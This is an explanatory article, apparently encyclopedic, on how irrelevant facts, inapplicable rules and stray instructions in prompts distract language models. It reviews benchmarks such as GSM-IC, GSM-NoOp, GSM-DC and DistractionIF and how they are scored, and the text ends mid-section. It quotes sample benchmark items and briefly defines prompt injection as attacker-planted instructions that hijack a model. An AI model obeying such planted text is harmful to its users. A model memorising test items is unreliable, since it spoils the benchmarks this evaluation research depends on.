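# Distraction of language models by irrelevant instructions and context in prompts

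## What counts as irrelevant text in a prompt

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by continuing the text it is given, which is called the prompt. Prompts often contain irrelevant context, which is text that does not change what the correct answer or action is. Examples include a spare fact in a question, a rule meant for some other situation, and a page that a search returned by mistake. Ideally, irrelevant context would not affect what the model does, but sometimes it changes the model's answer or action, and researchers call this change distraction. A distractor is a piece of irrelevant text that a researcher adds to test whether the model's behaviour changes.

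### Prompts, agents and their rules

A prompt to a commercial model usually consists of a system prompt followed by the user's request. The system prompt is standing text in which the operator (the business that deploys the model) sets out the model's role, its limits and the form of its replies. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 leaked and reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors, describes this text as the main control that product teams have over a model. The context window is everything the model can refer to while it writes, including the reply so far. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, compares it to a working memory. The window has a limit, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

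Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models that use tools on their own in a loop. The model looks up a record, reads the result, chooses a next step, and continues until the job is done. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the surrounding software sends the system prompt again with each request to the model. A rule that is irrelevant to the current job is therefore in the prompt at every step.

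Operators mostly add rules to an agent's prompt because something has gone wrong. Anthropic advises them to start with a minimal prompt and add instructions for the failures they see in testing, which is sensible but makes the prompt longer with each addition. It also describes teams that try to write down every edge case in advance, and recommends against it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed and interviewed people who run deployed agents, found that long prompts usually build up gradually as operators add guardrails, exceptions and policies. Of the surveyed agents, 51.5% had prompts under 500 tokens and 12.1% had prompts of more than 10,000. The system prompts of coding agents also vary greatly in length. *Arbiter* (2026) counts 245 lines in Google's Gemini CLI, 298 in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 1,490 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Coding agents also read context files, which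 hold standing guidance, when they start work. Content is added to these files but rarely removed, according to research that *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) reviews.

Many of these rules are conditional. For *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 707 instructions for 50 real agents, each consisting of a system prompt and a user's query. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and the researchers reported that about 42.6% of constraints in real applications are conditional. A conditional rule is applicable when the task meets its condition. Otherwise it is inapplicable, but it remains in the prompt.

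Take a customer-service agent for an online shop, with 60 standing rules in its system prompt. A customer wants to send back a kettle that arrived last week and have the money returned. Six of the rules apply:

- establish who the customer is, by email address or by name and postcode;
- check that the order's status is "delivered";
- confirm the order number and the items to be returned;
- send the refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card;
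- list the details and get an explicit "yes" before changing anything in the database;
- make no more than one tool call at a time.

The other 54 rules cover topics such as orders that have not shipped, exchanges for another size, changes of address, lost parcels and wholesale accounts. The shop is imaginary, but the setting is realistic. All six rules appear, in slightly different words, in the retail policy that *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) took from τ-bench, an earlier test of customer-service agents. That policy has separate parts for cancelling, modifying, returning and exchanging an order, and the agent gets all of them whatever the customer wants.

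### Five kinds of added text

Suppose that someone now adds text to the refund agent's prompt. Discussions of distraction often lump together five quite different additions.

| Added text | An instance in the refund conversation | The correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | The customer mentions paying $35 for a toaster at the same shop last year | Stays the same |
| Unrelated filler | Ten pages about volcanoes come before the customer's message | Stays the same |
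| Inapplicable rule | "Cancel a pending order only if the customer no longer needs it or ordered it by mistake" | Stays the same, because this order has already arrived |
| Further applicable rule | "Before any refund, tell the customer how many days it will take" | Changes, because seven rules now apply |
| Stray instruction | The order record ends with a line that an export tool left behind: "Output as JSON" | Stays the same, because the line is only part of the record |

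An irrelevant fact looks like part of the problem. If a customer wants a refund for another item, the price they paid the same shop for a toaster is irrelevant, but it is the kind of figure a refund agent has to look for. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a well-known benchmark by adding one sentence of this kind to school maths problems.

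Filler has little or no meaning that could mislead a model. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) uses the purest kind, made of random sequences of three to eight letters, excluding any that are common in English. A model cannot mistake this text for evidence, so any effect it has must come from something other than its meaning.

The clearest example of inapplicable rules is a logic puzzle. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) give a model a chain of four rules (if X0 then X1, if X1 then X2, and so on up to X4), state that X0 holds, and ask whether X4 is true. Then they mix in idle rules such as "if Y0 then Y1", about things that appear nowhere else. The correct answer is "true" whether there is one idle rule or 128. A shop's idle rules are harder to separate from the relevant ones. The rule on cancellations mentions orders, reasons and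 customers, which are all present in the refund conversation, so the agent can tell that the rule is idle only by comparing its condition with the order's status.

Of the five additions, only the further applicable rule changes what a correct response is. A reply that was correct before the rule was added now breaks it if it leaves out the number of days. So when an agent does worse after gaining such a rule, the cause may be a harder task rather than the agent losing track of anything. Which rules apply can also change during a task. Qi and colleagues point out that a condition may depend on the model's own output, as in a rule that any reply of more than 100 words must contain a certain keyword. That rule applies only if the agent writes a long reply, so "six of 60" is a simplification to that extent.

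A stray instruction is text in the material to be processed that reads like a command, though neither the user nor the operator gave it. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual origins as editors' comments ("revise this paragraph"), leftovers from software interfaces, and side remarks in emails and meeting notes. The paper distinguishes these from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction to hijack the model, whereas a forgotten "Output as JSON" is left without malicious intent. The model should treat a stray instruction as data, which does not always mean leaving it out. If the task is to translate an order record containing such a line into French, a correct translation includes the line, in French.

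### The with-and-without experiment

To test whether added text harms a model's performance, a researcher runs the model on a task with a known right answer, both with and without the text, and keeps the settings and the rest of the prompt the same. Any difference in the results then comes from the added text or from chance.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore put each question to a model 20 times with nothing added and 20 times with an added passage, using each of ten passages of about 10,000 tokens twice. They also estimate how much difference would appear by chance if the passages had no effect, by resampling the answers from the plain runs and treating some as if they came from runs with a passage. They subtract this estimate from their measures of harm.

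Researchers also have to choose what to compare. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the model's success rate on question $i$ when the text is added. Most papers report the average of $\Delta_i$ over all questions, which is the change in overall accuracy. Zhang and colleagues call the average of $|\Delta_i|$ instability. If the added text makes the agent worse at refunding kettles and better, by the same margin, at refunding shoes, instability is positive even though overall accuracy is unchanged.

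A common fault in these experiments is adding text that changes the right answer. A tester might mention that the kettle arrived with a dent, intending this as an irrelevant detail, when one of the shop's 54 other rules requires a photograph of any damaged item. An agent that then asks for a photograph is correct, but the tester marks it down for distraction. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that their added sentences did not change the solutions. Su and colleagues checked all their scoring sheets by hand and corrected small mismatches in about 2% of cases. Islam and colleagues designed their puzzles so that the irrelevant rules are meant to share no names with the chain of rules that leads to the answer.

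The other fault, which is harder to avoid, is that adding irrelevant text makes the prompt longer as well as less relevant. Islam and colleagues keep the core chain at four steps while repeatedly doubling the number of idle rules from 1 to 128, so the prompt with the most idle rules is also by far the longest. If a model fails on that prompt, the rules may have confused it, or it may handle any long prompt badly. Similarly, removing the refund agent's 54 inapplicable rules makes its prompt both more relevant and much shorter, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show which change helped.

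To separate the effect of length from that of content, a tester can add a third prompt alongside the version with six rules and the version with all 60. It contains the six rules and enough text about volcanoes to match the token count of the other 54. If the volcano text does as much harm as the extra rules, that would suggest length is the cause, whereas harm from the rules alone would suggest their content is. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design for maths problems. It fills prompts to roughly 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens with one of three materials: other maths problems with worked solutions, the same problems without solutions, or prose from Wikipedia and the news. Prompts of the same size therefore differ only in how closely the added text resembles the task. A fair comparison also keeps the applicable rules in the same place, because filler can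 push them from the end of a prompt into its middle.

### Two ways to count obedience

When the task is to follow rules, "success" can mean two things. The per-rule rate is the share of individual rules that a model obeys. The all-rules rate is the share of responses in which it obeys every one. For $N$ prompts, with $C_i$ applicable rules in prompt $i$, and with $c_{ij}$ equal to 1 if the model obeys rule $j$ of that prompt and 0 if it does not:

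$$\text{per-rule rate}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C_i}c_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_i}\qquad\qquad\text{all-rules rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{C_i}c_{ij}$$

Qi and colleagues use the same pair under the names constraint success rate and instruction success rate.

The per-rule and all-rules rates can differ widely. Suppose the refund agent handles 100 refunds, with six applicable rules each, and commits 30 breaches in all. Its per-rule rate is 570 out of 600, or 95%. Its all-rules rate is 70% if the breaches fall in 30 different conversations, but 95% if the agent breaks all six rules in each of five conversations. Real breaches do seem to cluster. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the now outdated models from 2024 and early 2025 that Qi and colleagues tested, followed 59.8% of constraints and got everything right in 26.9% of cases. With about 12 constraints per prompt, the second figure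 would be well under 1% if breaches were independent. Prompts in which only a few constraints applied must explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The all-rules rate also falls as applicable rules are added, even if the model is no worse at any of them. An agent that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently, follows all of six rules in about 74% of conversations and all of 12 in about 54%, so a drop of that size is not evidence of distraction. Still, operators often care about the all-rules rate, because a refund to the wrong card is a failure even if the agent handled everything else well. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes how τ-bench, the source of the retail policy, gives an agent zero if it breaks any rule of the shop's policy, even if the customer gets what they came for.

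Both formulas count only the rules that apply. If the 54 idle rules counted as obeyed, the refund agent could break three of the six applicable rules and still score 57 out of 60, or 95%. Qi and colleagues leave out any conditional rule whose condition the case does not meet, and *Harness-IF* (2026), a test for coding agents, has "not applicable" as a verdict alongside "pass" and "fail". But leaving out the idle rules means that some mistakes are missed. An agent that demands a reason for cancellation from a customer whose kettle has already arrived has acted on a rule that does not apply, and neither rate includes that mistake. The tester also has to check what happened to the refund.

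### Four views of the findings

Researchers and engineers draw four conclusions from experiments like these. One is that models cannot reliably ignore irrelevant facts, so a number or a name ends up in the answer merely because it is in the prompt. Another is that the problem lies in stray instructions, which models obey as though the user had given them. A third is that quantity matters more than relevance, since models obey a smaller share of the rules in a prompt as the number of rules grows. The fourth is that these are largely weaknesses of older and smaller models, which the strongest models no longer have.

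## The case that models cannot reliably set irrelevant facts aside

Solving a school maths problem requires working out which of its facts the answer depends on. Suppose a model solves a problem, then gets it wrong when someone adds an irrelevant sentence. All the facts it needed are still there, in the same words. A model that had worked out what the answer depends on would have ignored the new sentence. So, the argument goes, its first answer came from something weaker than understanding, such as a resemblance to textbook problems in which every number gets used. If that is right, good scores on tidy test questions overstate how well the model would work for a shop whose customers include irrelevant details in their messages.

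One failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since the model might work out the dependencies correctly nine times in ten and slip on the tenth, as people do. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often added facts cause errors and whether a little help eliminates them.

### One idle sentence

The best-known evidence is GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), the benchmark that Shi and colleagues published in 2023. They started from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems with worked solutions, and picked 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. These were easy problems: 60 of them take two steps, and none takes more than seven. The researchers then put one extra sentence just before the question and varied three things about it:

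- **Topic.** In a problem about tickets for fairground rides, the sentence might mention a ride to the bus station, or it might give somebody's shoe size.
- **Name.** The sentence might be about a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem ("Jeanne's sister"), or about a stranger such as Tom.
- **Size of number.** The number in the sentence might be within a factor of ten of one in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range.

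The combinations came to 58,052 problems. To save money, the researchers used a random sample of 4,000, about 40 for each base problem. They tested two OpenAI models that are now long out of date, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

They also tried several ways of prompting. A chain-of-thought prompt contains an example problem with a step-by-step solution. In least-to-most prompting, the example solution first splits the problem into smaller questions. A third method had the model write a short Python program, and a fourth gave no example, only the words "Let's think step by step".

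One of the base problems says that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and asks for Jessica's age now. The added sentence is that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. Chain-of-thought prompting produced these two solutions:

| | Without the added sentence | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claire's age now | 20 − 2 = 18 | (skipped) |
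| Jessica's age now | 18 + 6 = 24 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| Father's age 20 years ago | (not needed) | 3 × 14 = 42 |
| Answer | 24 | 14 |

The model worked out the father's age but did not use it in its wrong answer. It also skipped a step it had managed before and subtracted six years instead of adding them. In the Python version, the model found Claire's age correctly but made the same subtraction, which gives 12. With least-to-most prompting, it wrote a long stretch of algebra about the father and concluded that Jessica is two years old.

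Other errors are simpler. In one problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, pays in $15 and takes out $4, so her balance is $76. When the researchers added that her mother's monthly rent is $10, the model subtracted the rent and answered $66 under all three methods.

### How GSM-IC keeps score

Shi and colleagues report two kinds of accuracy. Let $B$ be the set of base problems and $P(b)$ the set of variants made from base problem $b$, and let $c_p$ be 1 if the model solves variant $p$ and 0 if it does not. Then:

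$$\text{micro}=\frac{\sum_{b\in B}\sum_{p\in P(b)}c_p}{\sum_{b\in B}|P(b)|}\qquad\qquad\text{macro}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\;\prod_{p\in P(b)}c_p$$

Micro accuracy is the share of all variants that the model solves. Macro accuracy is the share of base problems that it solves no matter which sentence is added. Normalised accuracy is either figure divided by the model's accuracy on the base problems with nothing added, to adjust for some prompting methods being worse to begin with.

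An invented example with five base problems and ten variants of each shows how far apart the two can be:

| Base problem | Solved with nothing added | Variants solved (of 10) | Solved under every variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 9 | No |
| B | Yes | 9 | No |
| C | Yes | 9 | No |
| D | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| E | No | 1 | No |

The model solves 38 of 50 variants, so its micro accuracy is 76%. It solves every variant of only one problem, D, so its macro accuracy is 20%. Dividing both by the 80% of base problems it solved gives normalised figures of 95% and 25%. A reader could think the model almost immune to distraction after seeing only the 95%, or hopeless after seeing only the 20%.

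Least-to-most prompting did best on code-davinci-002. It solved 94 of the 100 base problems with nothing added. Its micro accuracy was 77.5%, and its macro accuracy, the share of problems solved under every sentence tested, was 18%. Chain-of-thought prompting solved 95 base problems, but its micro accuracy was 72.4% and its macro accuracy 6%. The paper says that no method consistently solved more than 18% of the problems it could originally solve when each of the sentences was added. However, 18% is the share of all 100 problems, and the share of the 94 is 19.1%.

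The headline figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because macro accuracy falls as testers add variants, just as the all-rules rate falls as operators add rules. A model that failed on a random 3% of variants would get all 40 right only about 30% of the time. The drop from 94% to 77.5% better measures how often an added sentence did harm, and it is still large for problems this easy. The errors were also spread very unevenly across base problems. If each variant had carried the same 22.5% chance of failure, the model would have gotten all 40 right for practically none of them.

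The topic of the added sentence affected accuracy most. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 solved 80.7% of variants when that sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. A name connected with the problem lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 68.3%, and a number similar in size to those in the problem lowered it from 74.6% to 70.2%. With least-to-most prompting, the name and the number barely changed micro accuracy.

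### What helped

Shi and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" at the top of the prompt. The second put a distractor in the solved example in the prompt, so that a problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples also mentioned that Liz has four peaches. The third, self-consistency, ran the model 20 times with some randomness and took the most common answer. The table gives micro and macro accuracy for code-davinci-002, in per cent.

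| Prompt | Chain-of-thought: micro | Chain-of-thought: macro | Least-to-most: micro | Least-to-most: macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.4 | 6 | 77.5 | 18 |
| With permission to ignore | 77.8 | 15 | 80.6 | 25 |
| With a distractor in the example | 76.8 | 14 | 80.7 | 28 |
| With a vote over 20 runs | 88.1 | 30 | 93.4 | 45 |

The permission sentence adds very little to the prompt, and it worked about as well as the example with the peaches. Neither changed accuracy much on ordinary GSM8K problems. Going from one example to four raised chain-of-thought accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3% to 66.3%, but lowered it from 70.8% to 69.4% on problems with irrelevant facts that took more than two steps. With the permission sentence, the drop on those longer problems was larger, from 76% to 70.6%.

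Voting across runs helped most. With both chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting, at least one of 20 runs gave the correct answer for 99.7% of problems. Twenty tries is a lenient test, but a model that could not tell what Lucy's balance depends on should not succeed so regularly. The models could usually find the right solution but often failed to, which supports the claim that they cannot reliably set irrelevant facts aside more than any claim that they cannot reason.

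### Clauses that look relevant

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used irrelevant details that are harder to dismiss than a stranger's shoe size because they concern the things the problem counts. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers, making 5,000 problems. In a version named GSM-NoOp, they also added a statement with no bearing on the answer. (In programming, a "no-op" is an instruction that does nothing.) Every prompt included eight worked examples.

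In one well-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The effect was far larger than in GSM-IC, and it appeared in much better models. These are average scores, in per cent, with and without the added statement:

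| Model | Without | With | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

All of these models are from 2024, so the results are dated. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 underlying problems, and only GPT-4o-mini collapsed under added distraction.

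Mirzadeh and colleagues tried adding solved examples to the prompt, but this mostly failed to help. In one experiment, the eight examples were versions of the same question with different numbers and without the irrelevant statement, so the model only had to repeat the calculation they showed. Scores hardly changed for the main models compared, although a few models that were weak on ordinary problems did much better. In another experiment, the examples were eight different GSM-NoOp questions whose solutions ignored the irrelevant statement. Llama3-8B scored the same as before, and Phi-3 scored slightly lower. Shi and colleagues had found that this second kind of example helped, but they used different models and easier distractors, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

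The researchers argue that models match a problem to similar ones from their training data and copy the steps. Textbook problems rarely contain an unneeded number, so a model trained on them learns to turn each statement into an operation. For instance, it treats "discount" as a multiplication wherever the word appears. They add that changing only the names in a problem shifts the scores more than one would expect for a schoolchild who understood the mathematics.

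Errors caused by irrelevant information do not by themselves show that a model has no grasp of arithmetic. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which such information made some children, and even adults, noticeably worse at solving problems, and nobody concludes that those people had no grasp of arithmetic. The size of the drop in models' performance, and the fact that eight solved copies of the question did not fix it, are better evidence than the errors alone.

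Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that several of the paper's findings were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues reject their critics' assumptions but accept that, under them, the gap between scores on GSM8K and on the re-filled templates is not significant. That gap is often only a few points. The drops on GSM-NoOp are much bigger. The irrelevant statements lowered GPT-4o's score by nearly 32 points, whereas its score varied by about 4.5 points either way across sets of questions.

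### Can the added clause be read as relevant?

People usually mention a fact for a reason, so a pupil who reads that five kiwis were small might decide that the question-setter wants them left out of the count. If many of the added statements invite that kind of reading, GSM-NoOp partly measures how models deal with ambiguous questions, and some of the "wrong" answers are defensible. Readers can check this against three of the items that Mirzadeh and colleagues print.

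The objection is weak for the kiwi problem. The question is how many kiwis Oliver has, and the small ones still count. To reach 185, a reader has to assume that he threw five away or gave them to somebody, which nothing in the problem suggests. The only support for the objection is the word "but", which introduces the small kiwis as though they were an exception.

In another item, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, ten notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. The question is how much he should pay now, assuming that prices were 10% cheaper last year because of inflation. The correct total is $291. OpenAI's o1-preview reduced every price by 10% and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid last year. The wording is clumsy, and a reader could perhaps take the listed prices as last year's, but then the total would be about $323, so the model's answer is wrong on either reading.

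The objection is strongest for the third item. A café sells loaves at $9 and muffins at $3. The question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The official answer is $60 ($90 − $30), since donating the items does not change what they cost. Both o1-preview and o1-mini compared only the items left after the donation and answered $39 ($63 − $24). The irrelevant fact is a condition inside the question, so a careful person could well assume that it was there to be used and also get $39.

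So ambiguous items probably cause some of the drop, but on this small sample they cannot cause most of it. The researchers also chose these three items to illustrate failure, so they may not be typical. Giving the whole set to people would settle the matter. If they subtracted the kiwis about as often as the models did, the fault would lie in the questions.

The objection is weaker against GSM-IC, because its creators looked for this problem. When a sentence about Kim's mother made it unclear who "she" was in the question, they replaced "she" with "Kim". They were also careful with sentences about money, because family members might share it.

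In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) make the opposite complaint about GSM-IC. They argue that its distractors are too easy to spot, and give as an example the sentence about Claire's father, a new character with no part in the question. They propose that an added condition should be numerically connected to things already in the problem, bring in no new story, leave every pronoun clear, and avoid words of contrast such as "but". In one of their examples, five friends share a restaurant bill of $25, and the restaurant adds a $5 service fee to bills over $26. The fee is a rule that doesn't apply, like the refund agent's rule on cancellations.

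If the distractors in GSM-IC are obvious, the models' failures in 2023 look worse. This complaint matters more for later models, because a high score on obvious distractors would not show that a model can handle a less obvious one, such as the service fee.

### Whole documents and odd instructions

News reports and blog posts often cite a study from MIT as evidence that irrelevant text ruins a model's reasoning, and its largest number is indeed dramatic. Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, tested 13 models on GSM8K problems with four kinds of addition. The average change in accuracy was:

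| Addition | Example | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated documents | Wikipedia pages, financial statements, news articles | −55.9 |
| An odd instruction | "Add the name of a color before every adjective" | −8.5 |
| Related details | Claire, who eats omelettes, is a fitness enthusiast | −7.0 |
| Related details and an odd instruction | Both of the above | −12.9 |

The figure for documents is weak evidence about whether models can set a fact aside. The documents filled up to 90% of the context window, and the prompt introduced them as context that the model "may find useful", which is not a normal way to present irrelevant material. About 30% of these runs produced no answer, often because the model fell into a loop of repeated text. Llama-3.1-8B never answered. These failures may be due more to the prompt's length than to its irrelevant content. The average also covers only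 ten models, because the researchers' access to Anthropic's three models did not allow prompts of that length. Among the ten, GPT-4o lost 62.5 points and o1-preview lost only 3.6.

The related details are closer to GSM-NoOp, and they did far less harm. Accuracy did not fall for GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-405B, and it fell 3.6 points for o1-preview, which is two of the 56 problems in each test. A difference of one or two problems is meaningless here, because Chatziveroglou and colleagues drew a fresh sample for each experiment and normally ran each problem once. One likely reason the related details did less harm is that a remark about Claire's fitness, for example, contains no number to subtract. Nearly all the examples the researchers gave for writing these details are like this, and some end with a hint about how to solve the problem.

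The odd instructions are a different case, because a model that obeys one is following the prompt. They did not always hurt performance. In one problem, Walt walks four miles on Monday, six times as many on Tuesday, and 41 in all by the end of Wednesday. At baseline, the model answered that he walked 11 miles on Wednesday. With an added instruction to end every sentence with an exclamation mark, it wrote out its steps and reached the correct answer, 13. The researchers found that in several models, the added instruction sometimes led to a step-by-step solution when the plain question had not.

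### More distractors and longer solutions

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark for testing what happens as the number of irrelevant facts increases. GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp cannot test this because each adds just one statement to a problem. For GSM-DC, a program generates a network of quantities, each calculated from others, and marks the path that leads to the answer. It then attaches quantities that are not on the path and turns the whole network into sentences. In one problem, the question is how many Meat Markets there are on Arts Campus. Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets, Science Park has one more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, and Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. The problem also includes the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering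 Campus, which is irrelevant to the question.

A program writes the problems, so the researchers could vary the number of distractors (one to 15) and solution steps (two to five) independently. They tested six models, with 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, xAI's Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% with 15. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%.

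Errors also rose faster when the solution was longer. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate $E$ with $m$ distractors and a solution of $r$ steps as roughly a power law:

$$E(m;r)\propto m^{\delta(r)}$$

A larger exponent $\delta$ means that each doubling of the distractors multiplies errors by a larger factor. The reported exponent for Grok-3-Beta is about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones, so a doubling would multiply errors by about 1.08 and 1.4 respectively. But the larger exponent cannot hold over the whole range. Grok-3-Beta's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% with one distractor to 81% with 15, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would have taken the error rate past 100% by the fourth distractor, so the formula is less trustworthy than the general finding that distractors increase errors more on problems with more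 steps.

The scoring is also strict, because a solution passes only if every equation in it is correct and uses only quantities that the model has already defined. Final-answer accuracy also fell as distractors were added, but by less. The problems use arithmetic modulo 5, in which numbers wrap round after 4, so 3 + 2 is 0 and the 16 Meat Markets become 1. In one failure that the researchers print, GPT-4o-mini used the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0 instead of 4, which is a mistake in unusual arithmetic rather than distraction. Adding distractors also makes the prompt longer, so the results do not separate the effect of distraction from the effect of length.

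In the part of the study most informative for this view, Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 problems with solutions of up to 15 steps. When the training problems contained no distractors, the model got every step right in 82% of clean test problems of that length but only 36% of those with distractors. Training on problems with many distractors raised accuracy on test problems with distractors to 78% and left accuracy on clean ones at 82%. On problems with solutions of 16 to 22 steps, both versions did badly, with or without distractors.

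This fits Mirzadeh and colleagues' explanation, since a model trained only on problems in which every fact matters was easily misled by irrelevant facts. It fits less well with their conclusion that further training would not easily fix this weakness. The fine-tuning they describe used problems with an extra relevant clause and no distractors, so it did not test whether training on distractors would help. At least for a small model and one artificial family of problems, training could teach it to ignore irrelevant facts.

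## The case that models treat stray instructions as meant for them

A second explanation attributes distraction to how models read rather than how well they reason. On this view, models learn from prompts in which nearly every sentence matters, so they learn to use whatever a prompt contains. They subtract an irrelevant number, as in GSM-NoOp, or act on a remark that resembles a request. Suppose the refund agent reads an order record that ends with "Output as JSON" and sends the customer her refund details as a block of code. It has kept track of the refund but treated the stray line as part of her request.

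### Why a reader expects relevance

People also look for a use in what others tell them, and they are usually right to. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation rests on a cooperative principle. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) explains that speakers and listeners act towards shared goals and assume that others do the same. One maxim Grice drew from this principle is to be relevant. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later revised the idea into a presumption of relevance. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) describes this as the presumption that what a speaker deliberately communicates is worth the listener's effort and is the most relevant thing the speaker could have offered, given their abilities and priorities.

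If a customer asks for a refund and adds that she is moving house on Friday, a good agent wonders why she mentioned it. But presuming that a detail is relevant only works if somebody chose to include it. Nobody decided to tell the agent "Output as JSON", so a reader who looks for a purpose in that line will invent one.

Research on school mathematics offers a close parallel. In a French study from 1980, researchers told first- and second-graders that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain is. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues report in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) that 78% of the pupils answered 36 or combined the two numbers in some other way. In a less absurd problem from Verschaffel and colleagues (1994), Steve buys four planks of 2.5 metres each, and the question is how many one-metre planks he can get from them. Multiplication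 gives ten, but each plank yields only two whole metres, so the answer is eight.

Pupils may know that the captain's age has nothing to do with sheep. But they have learnt what researchers call the "rules of the game", which are that a school problem has a numerical answer and that its numbers are there to produce it. Reusser and Stebler (1997), in *Every word problem has a solution*, found that pupils readily "solve" even unsolvable problems regardless of the facts, and attributed this partly to the setting in which they learn.

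The problems that researchers give to language models follow the same rules. Strohmaier and colleagues reviewed 213 studies and found that most of the popular collections consist of standard problems, which can be solved with straightforward arithmetic on the given numbers. They also cite an older finding that some models could answer 60% to 80% of the problems in two collections after researchers deleted the question. The models could do this only if the numbers and the wording around them usually indicate what to calculate.

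The comparison with pupils doesn't settle why models fail. A pupil may answer 36 because she expects every number to matter, or because she goes straight from numbers and keywords to a sum without picturing the ship. Strohmaier and colleagues think models do something like the second, which is closer to Mirzadeh and colleagues' explanation than to over-reading. Telling the solver that some of the information may be irrelevant should correct the first kind of mistake but not the second. When Shi and colleagues added a sentence like this to their prompts, it removed only about a fifth of code-davinci-002's errors under chain-of-thought prompting. For irrelevant facts and a model of that age, the expectation of relevance therefore explains only a small part of the errors.

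### Three remarks in a document

Stray instructions are a better test of over-reading, because a model can act on one while understanding everything else. Su and colleagues built DistractionIF, published in May 2026, to measure how often models do this. Each item has one main instruction, such as to translate, summarise or extract information from a reference text, and the text contains three stray instructions.

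In one item, the user asks the model to extract names, places, times and events from an email about a server failure. A thread of comments follows the incident log. One person asks the front-end team to wrap the mobile alert at 15 characters a line, another reminds people that Python scripts must follow a style standard, and a manager asks for the key points of the weekly summary as a numbered list. A correct reply extracts the information without acting on any of these comments.

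Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the items. For each item, the researchers gave the model a task and three kinds of remark, drawn at random from a pool, and told it to work the remarks into a realistic text of about 500 Chinese characters or the equivalent. They also varied whether the instruction appeared in the same message as the text, in a later message, or in the system prompt.

A reply passes only if it meets all five yes-or-no criteria. One covers whether the model did the task, three cover whether it ignored each remark, and the last covers whether the reply has the right format and meaning.

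The main result comes from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), passed an average of 65.97% of items across the three placements, while the largest, with 235 billion, passed 37.6%. Su and colleagues call this inverse scaling and attribute it to over-interpretation. In their account, a small model treats the whole text as one block of data, while a large one uses the text's structure to separate the real content from the rest, which it treats as guidance on what to do.

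Like the all-rules rate, this pass rate falls faster than the rates for the individual checks. If the checks were independent and equally hard, a pass rate of 66% would mean meeting each one about 92% of the time, and 37.6% would mean about 82%. That is still a substantial decline, and one would expect a larger model to do better.

### Perplexity as evidence for the cause

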